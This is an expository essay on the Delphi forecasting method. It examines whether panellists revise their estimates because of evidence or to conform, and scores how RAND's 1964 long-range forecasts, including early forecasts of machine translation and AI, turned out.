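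## Whether panellists move because of reasons or because of the majority

Feedback narrows a panel's range far more reliably than it improves the median. Panellists may be learning from one another, but not enough to correct an error they all share, or they may mostly be giving way to the majority. If an expert moves from 2055 to 2043 after reading that the panel median is 2040, the organisers can't tell from the numbers which explanation is right. But the two explanations imply different results in other situations, and researchers have tested several of these.

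### The rival predictions

Psychologists call it informational influence when people treat others' views as evidence, and normative influence when people want to fit in. Anonymity should weaken the wish to fit in, since nobody can see who disagreed with the majority. But Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, concluded from a review of social psychology that both kinds of pressure towards consensus remain in Delphi studies. For example, panellists may take a colleague's confidence as a mark of status, even when it is a poor guide to expertise.

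| Observation | If information moves panellists | If conformity moves panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves most | People furthest from the truth | People furthest from the median, wherever the truth lies |
| Feedback of numbers without reasons | Little movement | Plenty of movement |
| A false median | Panellists resist it | Panellists follow it |
| Effect on accuracy | Most changes are improvements | Changes help only when the majority is right |

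The two explanations often predict the same movement, because panellists who are far from the median are usually far from the truth as well. If the median is 2040 and the event happens in 2042, the panellist who forecast 2070 should move most under either explanation. A fair test has to compare panellists who are equally far from the median but at different distances from the truth.

A panellist who sensibly treats the median as evidence would follow a false median even without any wish to fit in. Experiments with false feedback can therefore show that a number alone moves people, but not why.

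### The pull of the median and the pull of the truth

Using his 1968 data, Dalkey plotted how often students changed an answer against how far it lay from their group's median. The chance of a change rose in almost a straight line until the answer was about twice as far from the median as the quartile was, then became erratic. Far more students moved exactly to the nearest quartile than would be expected if they were simply moving towards the median. A wish to be back inside the group's range explains this better than persuasion by new information, which would give students no particular reason to stop at a quartile.

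Dalkey also looked at distance from the true answer. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. He compared this to two forces, the "pull of the median" and the "pull of the true". Over most of the data, the pull of the median was so strong that it almost completely hid the pull of the true.

If the median is 1,000 and the true figure is 2,000, students who said 500 and 2,000 are both off the median by a factor of two. On Dalkey's data, the student at 500 would move further on average, whereas the two would move equally far if only the median mattered. Both may half remember something that suggests a high figure. That would give the student at 500 a second reason to move up, besides the median, and the student at 2,000 a reason to stay. Dalkey thought the groups still held some information after the first round that the second round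 brought out, though he couldn't explain how.

### Panellists who hold and panellists who move

Dalkey called the students who kept an answer "holdouts" and those who changed it "swingers". The holdouts' first-round answers tended to be more accurate than those of the swingers or the group as a whole. Parenté and Anderson-Parenté (1987) later used the same idea to explain why Delphi should work. In their account, informed panellists keep their forecasts while the others move, so the average shifts towards the forecasts of those who know most.

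In an invented example, six panellists keep forecasts that average 2040, while four swingers start with forecasts that average 2060. The swingers then move halfway to the panel's mean of 2048, so their average becomes 2054 and the panel's mean falls to 2045.6. If the event happens in 2042, the panel's error falls from 6 years to 3.6.

Dalkey assumes that the holdouts' mean is closer to the truth than the group's mean, and that the swingers move towards the group's mean without passing it. Under these assumptions, the group's mean must improve. Since the holdouts' mean is closer, the truth lies on their side of the midpoint between the two means. The group's mean moves towards the holdouts' mean but can't reach it, so it can't overshoot the truth by enough to end up farther away.

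The forecast in this example would improve even if the four swingers read no reasons, learned no facts and only gave way to the majority. Better accuracy after feedback therefore doesn't prove that panellists moved because of information.

Holding firm is not a reliable sign of knowledge either. Dalkey's holdouts clustered around the median, so they had little reason to move when they saw the feedback. Estimates near the middle of a group also tend to be more accurate than those at the edges. A student who guessed 1,000 by luck and saw a median of 1,000 would count as an accurate holdout.

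Dalkey also argued that more than convergence was going on, but his argument is weaker than he thought. He wrote that if the holdouts are more accurate than the whole group and the swingers merely converge, the holdouts will stay more accurate. Yet the number of cases in which the whole group beat its holdouts rose from 94 to 125 between the rounds. Convergence alone can also put the whole group ahead. If the event in the invented example happens in mid-2043, the holdouts are off by 3.5 years and the panel by 4.5, but after the swingers move halfway, the panel is off by only 2.1. The comparison of students equally far from the median is better evidence that information played some part.

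### Why some groups must answer again without feedback

People change their answers when asked the same question twice, even if they hear nothing in between. Without a control group that answers twice without feedback, an experimenter may attribute changes to feedback that would have happened anyway.

Suppose each expert's answer is a settled belief plus a momentary slip, such as a careless calculation. Beliefs and slips vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, so the answers have a standard deviation of about 14 years. If an expert answers 14 years later than the group mean, half of that gap is probably due to a slip. When asked again, such experts will on average answer only 7 years later than the mean. Experts with extreme answers therefore tend to move towards the centre even if they haven't seen anyone else's answers.

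If the slips are as large the second time, other experts move outwards and the spread stays the same. But if the experts think harder and halve the typical slip to 5 years, the standard deviation falls by a fifth, from 14.1 years to 11.2. Distance from the median can therefore predict movement, and the panel can converge, even if panellists don't influence each other.

With a control group, the experimenter can subtract the narrowing that occurs without feedback. If the interquartile range falls from 20 years to 12 in the groups that get feedback and from 20 to 17 in those that don't, feedback accounts for about five of the eight years of narrowing.

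Participants often say they changed their minds because they had time to think. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) collected 2,298 reasons for changed scores in three health-research surveys. "Time to reflect" was the most common, with 482 mentions. Vicarious thinking, or considering the question from other people's point of view, was second with 424. Participants linked 291 of these, only about 13% of all the reasons, to seeing other people's scores. The true share may be larger, because people don't always notice that a majority has swayed them and may not like to admit it.

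### Panels that saw false results

Organisers can tell whether panellists are moving towards the median or towards the truth by showing them a false median. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer did something similar, using the average rating instead of the median, with the class that rated goals for a hypothetical transport project. After the first round, they picked the goal of keeping construction and operating costs low, on which the 21 participants agreed fairly well, and sent back a false distribution of ratings with a markedly different average.

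In the second round, several people moved away from the true average and towards the false one. The organisers then reported the real second-round ratings. By the third round, most of this shift had reversed, although ratings stayed slightly lower. The average was 6.1 out of 9 in the first round and 5.9 in the fourth.

Scheibe and his colleagues concluded that most participants wanted to be closer to what they took to be the consensus. The reversal supports this, because people convinced by an argument would have had no reason to return to their old ratings when the reported average changed back. The false feedback also contained only numbers, so there were no arguments to convince them. But the evidence comes from one goal in one class, with no control group, and nobody's rating could be checked for accuracy because the importance of a goal has no correct value.

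In the same study, panellists who stayed closest to the most popular ratings in the third round reported more difficulty exchanging ideas through the feedback and were less satisfied with the whole procedure. One would expect the opposite if they had moved because the feedback taught them something.

A better-designed test in the 1970s gave two groups of 30 US Air Force officers the same 30 factual statements. One group received false statistics on 15 of them and the other on the remaining 15, so each group served as a control for the other. The organisers largely steered the answers to the values they wanted, and extra rounds moved the answers further. The officers who received false statistics also became less confident overall.

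Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes and showed them a deceptive group answer. Most moved towards it despite their relevant skills. The effect grew with repetition, and the participants mostly became more confident. A wrong group median can therefore make people more confident in a less accurate answer.

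These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that panellists accept only information that fits the facts. The participants were not necessarily weak-willed, because a person who expects 30 colleagues to be right on average has good reason to move towards their reported answer. Their mistake was to trust a false report. Panellists in an honest study see the true median, but it is just as misleading when their colleagues share an error.

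### Reasons compared with numbers

*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) points out that organisers can feed back individual estimates, summary statistics or arguments. If panellists moved only to conform, showing them the median with reasons would have the same effect as showing them the median alone.

In 1968, Dalkey found in one experiment that students who read one another's reasons improved no more than a control group. Students whose second answers lay outside the group's earlier interquartile range had to write down their reasons, which Dalkey summarised and sent round with the new median and quartiles. The control group wrote reasons only in the last round, and nobody else saw them, so that Dalkey could check whether writing reasons made a difference by itself. Perhaps the students had few useful reasons to give, since someone guessing an almanac figure can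 rarely offer more than a vague impression.

In the RAND study *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) asked two groups 20 general-knowledge questions and varied the feedback. Dalkey had hoped to weaken the pull of the median by hiding it and telling each person only where their own answer ranked in the group, for example that it was higher than 80% of the others. This improved accuracy no more than the usual median and quartiles did. But when the researchers added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, accuracy rose significantly and people changed more of their answers.

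So people do use good information when they get it, and it can move them more than seeing the median alone does. But the organisers chose and supplied the fact, knowing the true answer. In a real panel, the facts have to come from panellists who don't know what will happen, and those facts are mixed with arguments that point the wrong way.

The most direct comparison of reasons with numbers is an experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996 and describe in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. Participants forecast economic and political events and could then revise their forecasts. One set of groups received no feedback, another received means and medians, and a third received other members' reasons without averages.

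| Feedback | How much people changed their forecasts | Whether the changes improved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | More | Not in general |
| Means and medians | More | Not in general |
| Reasons only | Less | They tended to |

Accuracy improved most in the groups that received reasons. Rowe and Wright took this to mean that informational influence changes opinions less than normative influence does, but is more useful.

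But members of the groups without feedback also made large changes, though they had no majority to follow. Much of the movement in the groups that saw averages may therefore have been second thoughts instead of conformity. This doesn't affect the finding that reasons made people's changes more accurate. Reasons can still expose people to majority influence, because readers can often tell an author's position from the reason given. If seven out of eight people explain why oil prices will rise, the reader can work out the majority view without seeing an average.

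*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* also cites Best (1974) for some evidence that medians with reasons work better than medians alone. Rowe and Wright recommend collecting reasons from every panellist, including those near the median, since two people can give the same date for different reasons. Under the older procedure, only the outliers had to explain themselves, so the group heard their reasons but nobody examined the majority's. In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe concluded that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate when a group is varied and protects its minority's opinion.

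### When a majority fails to move people

Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, studied whether the majority, a panellist's expertise and a panellist's confidence influence changes of judgment. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, asked whether Delphi makes forecasts better or "simply induces consensus". They studied people forecasting Australian rules football matches and found support for the view that less confident forecasters are more likely to change their minds. Such changes help only if the more confident forecasters also know more.

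Twelve years later, a larger experiment tested the influence of majorities more strictly. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people ten short-term forecasting questions. Participants answered yes or no, gave a reason and stated their confidence. They then read between 6 and 18 answers, with reasons, that the researchers had prepared from the replies of 30 other people. Two-thirds of these answers always contradicted the participant's own, so someone who had said "yes" saw a two-to-one majority for "no", and vice versa.

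Everyone faced a majority that disagreed with them, so only the reasons could indicate which answer was right. A tendency to conform would have moved people who were right as easily as people who were wrong.

Participants rarely changed their answers. Even in the conditions with the most movement, they changed only slightly more than one in ten. Those who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking changed answers more often, while confidence made no difference. Bolger and colleagues had expected larger groups and a greater variety of reasons to improve accuracy up to a point, but neither had a significant effect on it.

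Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced, so accuracy didn't improve overall. This result is still compatible with the information explanation. On eight of the ten questions, most participants started with the right answer, so more right answers than wrong ones could change. Suppose 70 people out of 100 start right and 30 start wrong, and five in each group change. Then 7% of the people who were right have changed, compared with 17% of those who were wrong. With figures like these, people who were wrong would be more than twice as likely to change, as we would expect under the information explanation.

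The reasons sometimes made forecasts worse, and on one question changes for the worse clearly outnumbered changes for the better. Bolger and colleagues point out that a forecast can fail even when it rests on the best arguments available at the time. For example, there may be an excellent argument that a government will probably not act, and the government may act anyway. This limits how much exchanging reasons can improve a forecast, however open-minded the panellists are.

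The small amount of movement also suggests that panellists can be influenced too little as well as too much. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, describe a person's own opinion as one of the main obstacles to making good use of other people's opinions. Someone who should move 80% of the way to the group's average but moves only 30% has underused the evidence, even if conformity caused all of that movement.

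It isn't obvious why majorities moved Tolon's mathematicians and the Air Force officers but hardly moved these participants. The question format probably matters, because a panellist can shift a date by a few years but can only keep or reverse a yes-or-no answer. Bolger and colleagues say that real Delphi surveys usually show much more opinion change than their experiment did, and name the yes-or-no format as a possible cause.

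### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Researchers outside the Delphi tradition have studied the same process under the name "wisdom of crowds". Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, had 144 people answer each of several factual questions five times. Between rounds, some participants saw the average of their group's answers, some saw every answer, and a control group saw nothing. Seeing other people's answers made the estimates more alike and the participants more confident, but it did not reduce the collective error. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of estimates.

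In a published reply, Farrell (2011) argued that social influence had made the individual participants more accurate. Lorenz and his colleagues answered that individuals can improve while the group's range of views becomes too narrow. Both can be right, as with the five experts whose individual forecasts became more accurate on average while the group's mean stayed six years off.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported a more favourable result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They placed participants in online networks and showed them the average answer of their connections. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, the groups' estimates became more accurate as they converged. The estimates were more likely to get worse in centralised networks, where one person influenced everyone else.

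Part of the disagreement comes from how accuracy is measured. When a few guesses are very high, different averages can move differently. Suppose five people estimate a quantity at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 4,000. They see the mean, 1,100, and each moves halfway towards it, to 600, 650, 750, 950 and 2,550. The table gives the error before and after this move for two possible true answers. The geometric mean is the average on a logarithmic scale.

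| Measure | Estimate before and after | Error if the truth is 500 | Error if the truth is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,100 → 1,100 | 600 → 600 | 100 → 100 |
| Median | 400 → 750 | 100 → 250 | 600 → 250 |
| Geometric mean | 480 → 933 | 20 → 433 | 520 → 67 |
| Average individual error | – | 920 → 600 | 1,100 → 520 |

These five people behave identically in both cases, but an experimenter could report that influence improved their accuracy, harmed it or had no effect, depending on the measure and the question. Individual accuracy improves in both columns, so Farrell's point doesn't settle whether the group gained.

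The network matters because it determines whose error spreads. For example, nine experts might have an average forecast of 2038 while a tenth says 2060, which gives a group mean of 2040.2. If all ten see this mean and move halfway towards it, the mean stays the same. If the nine see only the tenth expert's forecast, the tenth sees only the average of the nine, and everyone moves halfway, the mean rises to 2049. This makes the mean much less accurate if the event happens in 2040, but clearly more accurate if it happens in 2055.

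Network shape can't explain the whole difference between the two experiments, however, because no participant in Lorenz's groups had a dominant position either. Everyone saw the average or the full set of answers. As Becker and his colleagues argued, decentralised groups improve only if people with better estimates hold on to them more firmly than others do. The results of *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) support this. The tendency can be stronger on some questions than on others. Lorenz's experiment also had only 144 participants, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

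The condition can fail when most people share a wrong intuition, because those who hold firm may then be wrong. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* explains that a crowd exchanging feedback can converge on a very poor answer if people herd towards it.

A standard Delphi panel resembles a decentralised network, because everyone sees the same median and no one's forecast carries extra weight. But all panellists also read the written reasons. If only one outlier writes a vivid and persuasive paragraph, that person can gain the kind of influence a central member has in a network, even though the paragraph is anonymous.

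### What a Delphi study needs to record

Organisers can't tell from the median and interquartile range published for each round whether panellists changed their forecasts because of new information or to conform with the majority. To tell, they need records of each panellist's forecasts, and preferably some variation in what the panellists see.

| Record | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
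| Each person's answers in every round, linked by an anonymous code | Who moved, how far, and whether dropouts changed the range |
| The exact feedback each person saw | Whether people moved towards the median or stopped at a quartile |
| First-round confidence and expertise ratings | Whether less knowledgeable people moved more |
| Reasons for forecasts and for changes | Whether people who moved could name a new fact or argument |
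| Second answers from people who saw no feedback | How much change came from second thoughts |
| Answers to some questions with checkable results | Whether people far from the truth moved more than others equally far from the median |

The last two rows require the most participants, because a proper comparison needs many real groups. Bolger and colleagues calculate that comparing groups of five with groups of nine would take 840 participants, with 60 groups of each size. Their own method, in which each participant responds to answers collected earlier, would take 120, plus up to about 60 people to supply those answers. Few organisers of expert panels could find even that many specialists, but they could use the same method with fewer people and report the uncertainty.

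Organisers can also measure the median's influence without deceiving anyone. Suppose they split a panel of 60 at random into two halves and give everyone the same reasons. They show each half the median of a different random sample of 15 first-round forecasts, and tell panellists that it comes from such a sample. By chance, one half sees 2036 and the other 2044. If both halves started with the same average forecast, and the second half's revised forecasts average four years later than the first half's, the revised averages differ by half as much as the medians. Since both halves read the same reasons, this difference must come from the medians they saw, apart from chance differences between the halves.

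This experiment still can't separate a wish to fit in from sensible trust in other experts, but the confidence ratings and checkable questions help. Panellists who use the median as evidence should move further on subjects they know less about, and on checkable questions their changes should usually bring them closer to the truth. If they move just as far on the subjects they know best, and their answers there get less accurate, they are probably conforming.

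Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 soon enough to judge the panel by it, but the organisers can add questions about the same field that will resolve within a year, such as the cost of a component or the result of a planned trial. Panellists may behave differently on these questions because they have better information about next year than about 2050. Even so, if they abandon good short-range forecasts to join a wrong majority, readers have little reason to trust their agreement on the long-range questions.

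## How long-range Delphi forecasts turned out, early AI forecasts included

Most of the dates that RAND's panels gave in 1964 have passed, so we can now compare them with what happened. This is harder than checking answers to almanac questions, because many of the events still haven't happened and the questionnaires described others so loosely that two judges could date them decades apart.

### Scoring a dated forecast

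The simplest score is the signed error:

signed error = panel median − year of the event

If a panel forecasts 1990 for an event that happens in 2010, its signed error is −20 years, so a minus sign means the forecast was too early. Signed errors show whether a panel leans one way. A panel whose errors are all −20 years is too optimistic, while one whose errors are split evenly between −20 and +20 is uncertain but has no lean.

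A scorer can also check whether the event fell between the quartiles. Readers often assume it has an even chance of doing so. If they were right, then over many questions about half of the outcomes would fall inside that range.

If a panel forecast that an event would happen in 1986 and it still hasn't happened by 2026, the signed error is −40 years or worse. Leaving such events out would make the panel look more accurate than it was. Suppose a panel forecast 1990 for ten events, and four happened in 1992 but the other six still haven't happened by 2026. The median error is two years for those four, but at least 36 years for all ten.

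Vague wording is a bigger problem. Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for a gradual development. Their item on correcting hereditary defects by modifying genes had a final median of 2000. Doctors treated the first patient in an authorised gene-therapy trial in 1990, a French team reported the first clear success in 2000, and regulators first approved a gene-editing treatment in 2023. The forecast was therefore ten years too late, exactly right or 23 years too early, depending on which event counts. A scorer can apply both a loose and a strict reading. Ideally, the judges should date the event without knowing the panel's forecast.

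A single probability forecast can hardly be scored. The war panel's median estimate was a 10% chance of another major war within ten years. No such war occurred, but that was the likely outcome whether the true chance was 1%, 10% or 30%.

### What the 1964 panels got right and wrong

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), an informal look back at the study published by RAND, lists artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translation among the predictions that came true, and gravity control among the misses. Bauman used no scoring rule and mostly didn't check whether events had happened on time. She was also generous in some of her judgments. For example, she counted one prediction as correct because robots have eliminated some jobs, but the panel's item was that automation of office work and services would displace 25% of the workforce.

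The next table covers six forecasts with printed quartiles and fairly clear outcomes. The outcomes come from well-known public events, and no independent panel has judged them.

| Forecast | Median | Quartiles | Outcome by October 2026 | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | 1969 | −1 year |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Not yet | −40 years or worse |
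| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not yet | −36 years or worse |
| Making rocket propellant on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 | Not yet | −36 years or worse |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not yet | −32 years or worse |
| Commercial ballistic transport around the world | 2000 | 1985–never | Not yet | −26 years or worse |

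Only satellite communications arrived within the interquartile range of forecast dates. The range for ballistic transport extended to "never", so it covered every possible outcome after 1985.

The panellists also allowed too little for uncertainty. The years by which they thought an event 90% likely were typically 1.8 times as far ahead as the years by which they thought it 50% likely. At that ratio, the 90% years for all four forecasts have passed: about 2004 for fusion, 2011 for weather control and lunar propellant, and 2018 for immunisation.

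These six forecasts are not a fair sample of the study's forecasts. Gordon and Helmer printed the dates for most of them because the technologies might have military uses, and that selection favoured dramatic inventions over modest ones. Some of the panels' other forecasts were much more accurate. For example, the space panel's chart, which lists events in order of median date, puts a crewed Moon landing between items dated 1968 and 1970, and Apollo 11 landed in 1969.

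The space panel agreed very closely on events less than 15 years away. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep. The American government was paying for a Moon landing by the end of the decade, so the panellists were partly reporting a plan. Their forecasts beyond that plan failed. Gordon and Helmer's picture of 1984, which they put together from the medians, included a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, none of which has happened.

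The weapons panel shows how much forecast dates depend on funding. Its members gave two dates for each weapon, one assuming that policy stayed the same and one assuming that the government launched a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, they expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. When they then had to give a single date, they had to guess whether there would be a crash programme, and their ranges became about 1.4 times as wide (a 30% loss of precision). The other panels did not give separate dates for different policies, so their forecasts contain hidden assumptions about spending, another possible source of shared error.

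The population panel erred in the other direction. Its median forecast was 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. It expected about 8 billion by 2100, a figure the world passed in 2022. Extending the 1963 population of about 3.1 billion at 2% a year, roughly the growth rate at the time, would have given a more accurate 6.4 billion for 2000 but an implausible 47 billion for 2100. The panel was right that growth would slow, but expected this to happen too soon.

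### The forecasts about AI

Gordon and Helmer also showed most of the automation panel's forecasts as bars on a chart, in order of median date. They printed a few of the medians elsewhere in the report, and the table uses these as upper and lower limits for the medians in between. A plus sign means the event came before the forecast date.

| Item | Panel median | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
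| Language translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | 1970 (+4 to +9 years) | About 2016 (−37 to −42) |
| Interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | Mid-1970s (about +4 to +15) | Not yet (−36 or worse) |
| Robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979–1990 | 2002 (−12 to −23) | Not yet (−36 or worse) |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2023 at the earliest (−33 or worse) | No agreed date |
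| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | 2020 (−10 to −30) | Not yet (−16 or worse) |

Two panels forecast machine translation. The science panel's item was "automated language translators", with a median between 1971 and 1975, while the automation panel required correct grammar and gave a slightly later date. Two years after the study, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. The US Air Force still began using a program called SYSTRAN for rough translations of Russian in 1970, so both panels' dates were a little late if rough translations count. Programs that wrote mostly grammatical text in many languages arrived only around 2016, when Google switched its translation service to neural networks.

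The medical item didn't specify how accurate the system had to be or whether doctors had to use it. In the mid-1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that identified likely bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics, but hospitals never adopted it for routine use. If a research program counts, the panel's forecast date was too late. If machines must interpret patients' symptoms in ordinary care without a doctor, it still hasn't happened. Some panellists had argued for a much later date because symptoms were hard to quantify and the rules for diagnosis would need constant revision as bacteria and viruses adapted.

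The robot item combined three jobs of very different difficulty. Remote-controlled cameras now inspect sewers, and a popular robot vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002, but robots that do general housework are still not widely used. Gordon and Helmer seem to have found the item hard to date, since their summary lists menial robot services in the world of 2000 and household robots in the world of 2100.

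Automated highways and car autopilots were also a single item, although one depends on rebuilding roads and the other on improving cars. Driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020 and run on ordinary roads. Nobody has built a network of automated highways, and better cars may have made one unnecessary. The panel may have foreseen self-driving cars but expected the wrong technology to make them possible.

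The forecast of a machine with a high IQ is the easiest of the five to score because the organisers defined the task. The machine had to answer standard test questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, so a program that solves only number puzzles doesn't qualify. Widely used language models that could read both text and diagrams arrived in 2023. The year one first passed is debatable, because the test questions may have been in its training data and because only about one person in 2,300 scores above 150 on the usual scale, which leaves few people to compare a machine with. Whichever year is chosen, the panel's forecast was at least 33 years too early.

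This item also shows what convergence can do to a forecast:

| Questionnaire | Median | Quartiles | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 1995 | 1985–2025 | 40 years |
| Fourth | 1990 | 1984–2000 | 16 years |

Between the third and fourth questionnaires, the range shrank by more than half while the median moved five years further from the outcome. If we take 2023 as the date of the event, it fell between the quartiles in the third questionnaire but not in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer had added their definition of the task between the two rounds, which was a reason to expect the machine sooner, but the panel's forecast was already too early in the third. The item on hereditary defects shows the same pattern if read strictly, because 2023 lies between the quartiles of the second questionnaire (1982–2033) but outside the final ones (1990–2010).

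Optimism among AI researchers may have contributed to the shared error. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973, though it adds that people commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known predictions. A panel surveyed in 1963 and 1964 would probably have reflected that optimism whichever experts it included. But the forecasts for fusion and space travel were at least as far off, so the problem wasn't limited to AI.

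### Whether narrower ranges went with smaller errors

In the 1964 study, the interquartile range was on average about as long as the time from the study to the median date. The median typically lay a third of the way from the lower quartile to the upper. An event with a median date of 2000, 36 years ahead, would therefore have had quartiles of about 1988 and 2024. A narrow range mostly meant that the panel expected the event soon.

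The next table therefore also gives each range divided by the number of years from 1964 to the median.

| Forecast | Interquartile range | Range ÷ years ahead | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite communications | 3 years | 0.75 | −1 year |
| Weather control | 13 years | 0.50 | −36 years or worse |
| High-IQ machine | 16 years | 0.62 | −33 years or worse |
| General immunisation | 17 years | 0.57 | −32 years or worse |
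| Fusion power | 20 years | 0.91 | −40 years or worse |
| Propellant on the Moon | 40 years | 1.54 | −36 years or worse |

The forecast for satellite communications, the only accurate one, had by far the narrowest range in years. But relative to the time ahead, the panel agreed less on it than on weather control, immunisation or the high-IQ machine, all of which it got badly wrong. Readers could easily have taken ranges of 13 to 17 years, for events about 25 years away, as a sign that the panel knew the answer.

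The table can't show whether the degree of agreement distinguishes bad forecasts from worse ones, because the minimum error for events that haven't happened is the time since the median forecast date. Fusion has the largest minimum error of these events because the panel gave it the earliest date, but it may still arrive before the others.

Gordon and Helmer's four charts of technologies give medians and quartiles for 136 items, so it is possible to test properly whether forecasts with narrower ranges had smaller errors. Several judges would have to date each outcome under rules set in advance, then compare errors among items with similar forecast dates. Otherwise, a correlation between range and error might show only that near events are easier to predict than distant ones.

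The judges could also test whether convergence made the forecasts more accurate. The automation panel converged least. Its median item kept 73% of its original range of answers, compared with 60% in the science panel, 63% in space and 61% in weapons. Comparing the panels' accuracy would require the missing outcomes. Even then, four panels on different subjects would show little about the effect of convergence, and it would be more useful to compare items within each panel.

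### Later surveys and what their scores can mean

In 1973, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute ran a Delphi study on AI, published as *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They divided the field into areas and thought up products that progress in each might lead to. They then asked AI experts when each product would exist as a prototype, when it would be on the market, and whether its possible uses and effects on society were likely and desirable.

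Asking for separate dates for a prototype and a commercial service removes much of the ambiguity in the 1964 items. In 1995, a research car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for nearly all of a drive across the United States, with people working the pedals. The public could not hail a driverless taxi until 2020. A forecast that "car autopilots" would arrive in 1995 could therefore be right for a prototype and 25 years early for a commercial service. A panel that gives both dates also shows how long it expects the move from prototype to market to take, which a scorer can check separately.

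Readers looking for Firschein and Coles's survey may find a different one under their names. According to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, that one appears to be an accidental duplicate of a survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, which their paper mentions. AI Impacts takes Michie's results as evidence that AI researchers soon moved from any extreme early optimism to views much like those of recent years. It also notes that collections of old AI forecasts are mostly public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than survey answers. The famous failed predictions are therefore a poor guide to what most researchers expected at the time.

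Japan's government has run much larger Delphi surveys on science and technology since the early 1970s, and its science-policy institute, NISTEP, has followed up on whether the topics were realised. The success rate in such a follow-up depends heavily on whether partial successes count. If judges find 30 of 100 topics fully realised and another 35 partly realised, the success rate is 30% without the partial successes and 65% with them.

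Such a rate doesn't measure how many years off the forecasts were either. If a panel forecast an invention for 1985 and it arrived in 2005, a check in 2010 would count it as realised, although the forecast was 20 years too early. The rate also tends to rise with each later check, because more of the inventions have arrived by then. To judge the dates, a reader needs the forecast year and the actual year for each topic.

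### Forecasts made without Delphi

The best-known technology forecasts of the period came from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. It listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright checked them in 2002. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", and 5 an absurd prediction. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

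About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best rated included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

The scale mixes up whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was. If five judges give a forecast a 2 and three give it a 3, the average is about 2.4 and the forecast fails, although most judges think it came true. If four judges give a forecast a 1 and four give it a 3, it passes with an average of 2, although only half the judges think it came true. The judges also differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded items and least on vague ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

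Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. If they meant that 90–95% of the innovations would arrive by 2000, they were far too confident. Muehlhauser favours this interpretation because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even bets, give or take a factor of five. That means chances of between 17% and 83%, so they should have given the innovations on the first list chances above 83%. He concedes that they may have meant something weaker, because it is hard to imagine them expecting so many radical and specific predictions to come true. He also notes that they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, so it is unclear how far they meant the book as a forecast.

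We can't conclude from the 45% that Delphi does better or worse than two authors writing a book. Gordon and Helmer's picture of 2000, which they assembled from the panels' medians, includes fusion power, control of regional weather, general immunisation, high-IQ machines, a universal language, propellant made on the Moon, people on Mars and commercial ballistic transport. None of these eight existed in 2000. But the picture covers only what they added to their world of 1984, so it leaves out the easier forecasts, while Kahn and Wiener's list contains many of them. A fair comparison needs the same items, dates and judges for both methods. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts at the time how likely Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations were, so even their score has no baseline.

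People also left out much of the uncertainty in the 1964 results when they passed them on. Helmer (1967) sorted forecasts for 2000 into three grades of likelihood in *Prospects of Technological Progress*, a paper for a conference in Tokyo. The "virtually certain" ones included a world population above five billion, automated translation, and a permanent colony on the Moon, which did not exist by 2000. Of six developments he called very probable, including competitive fusion power and immunisation against all bacterial and viral diseases, none had clearly happened by 2000.

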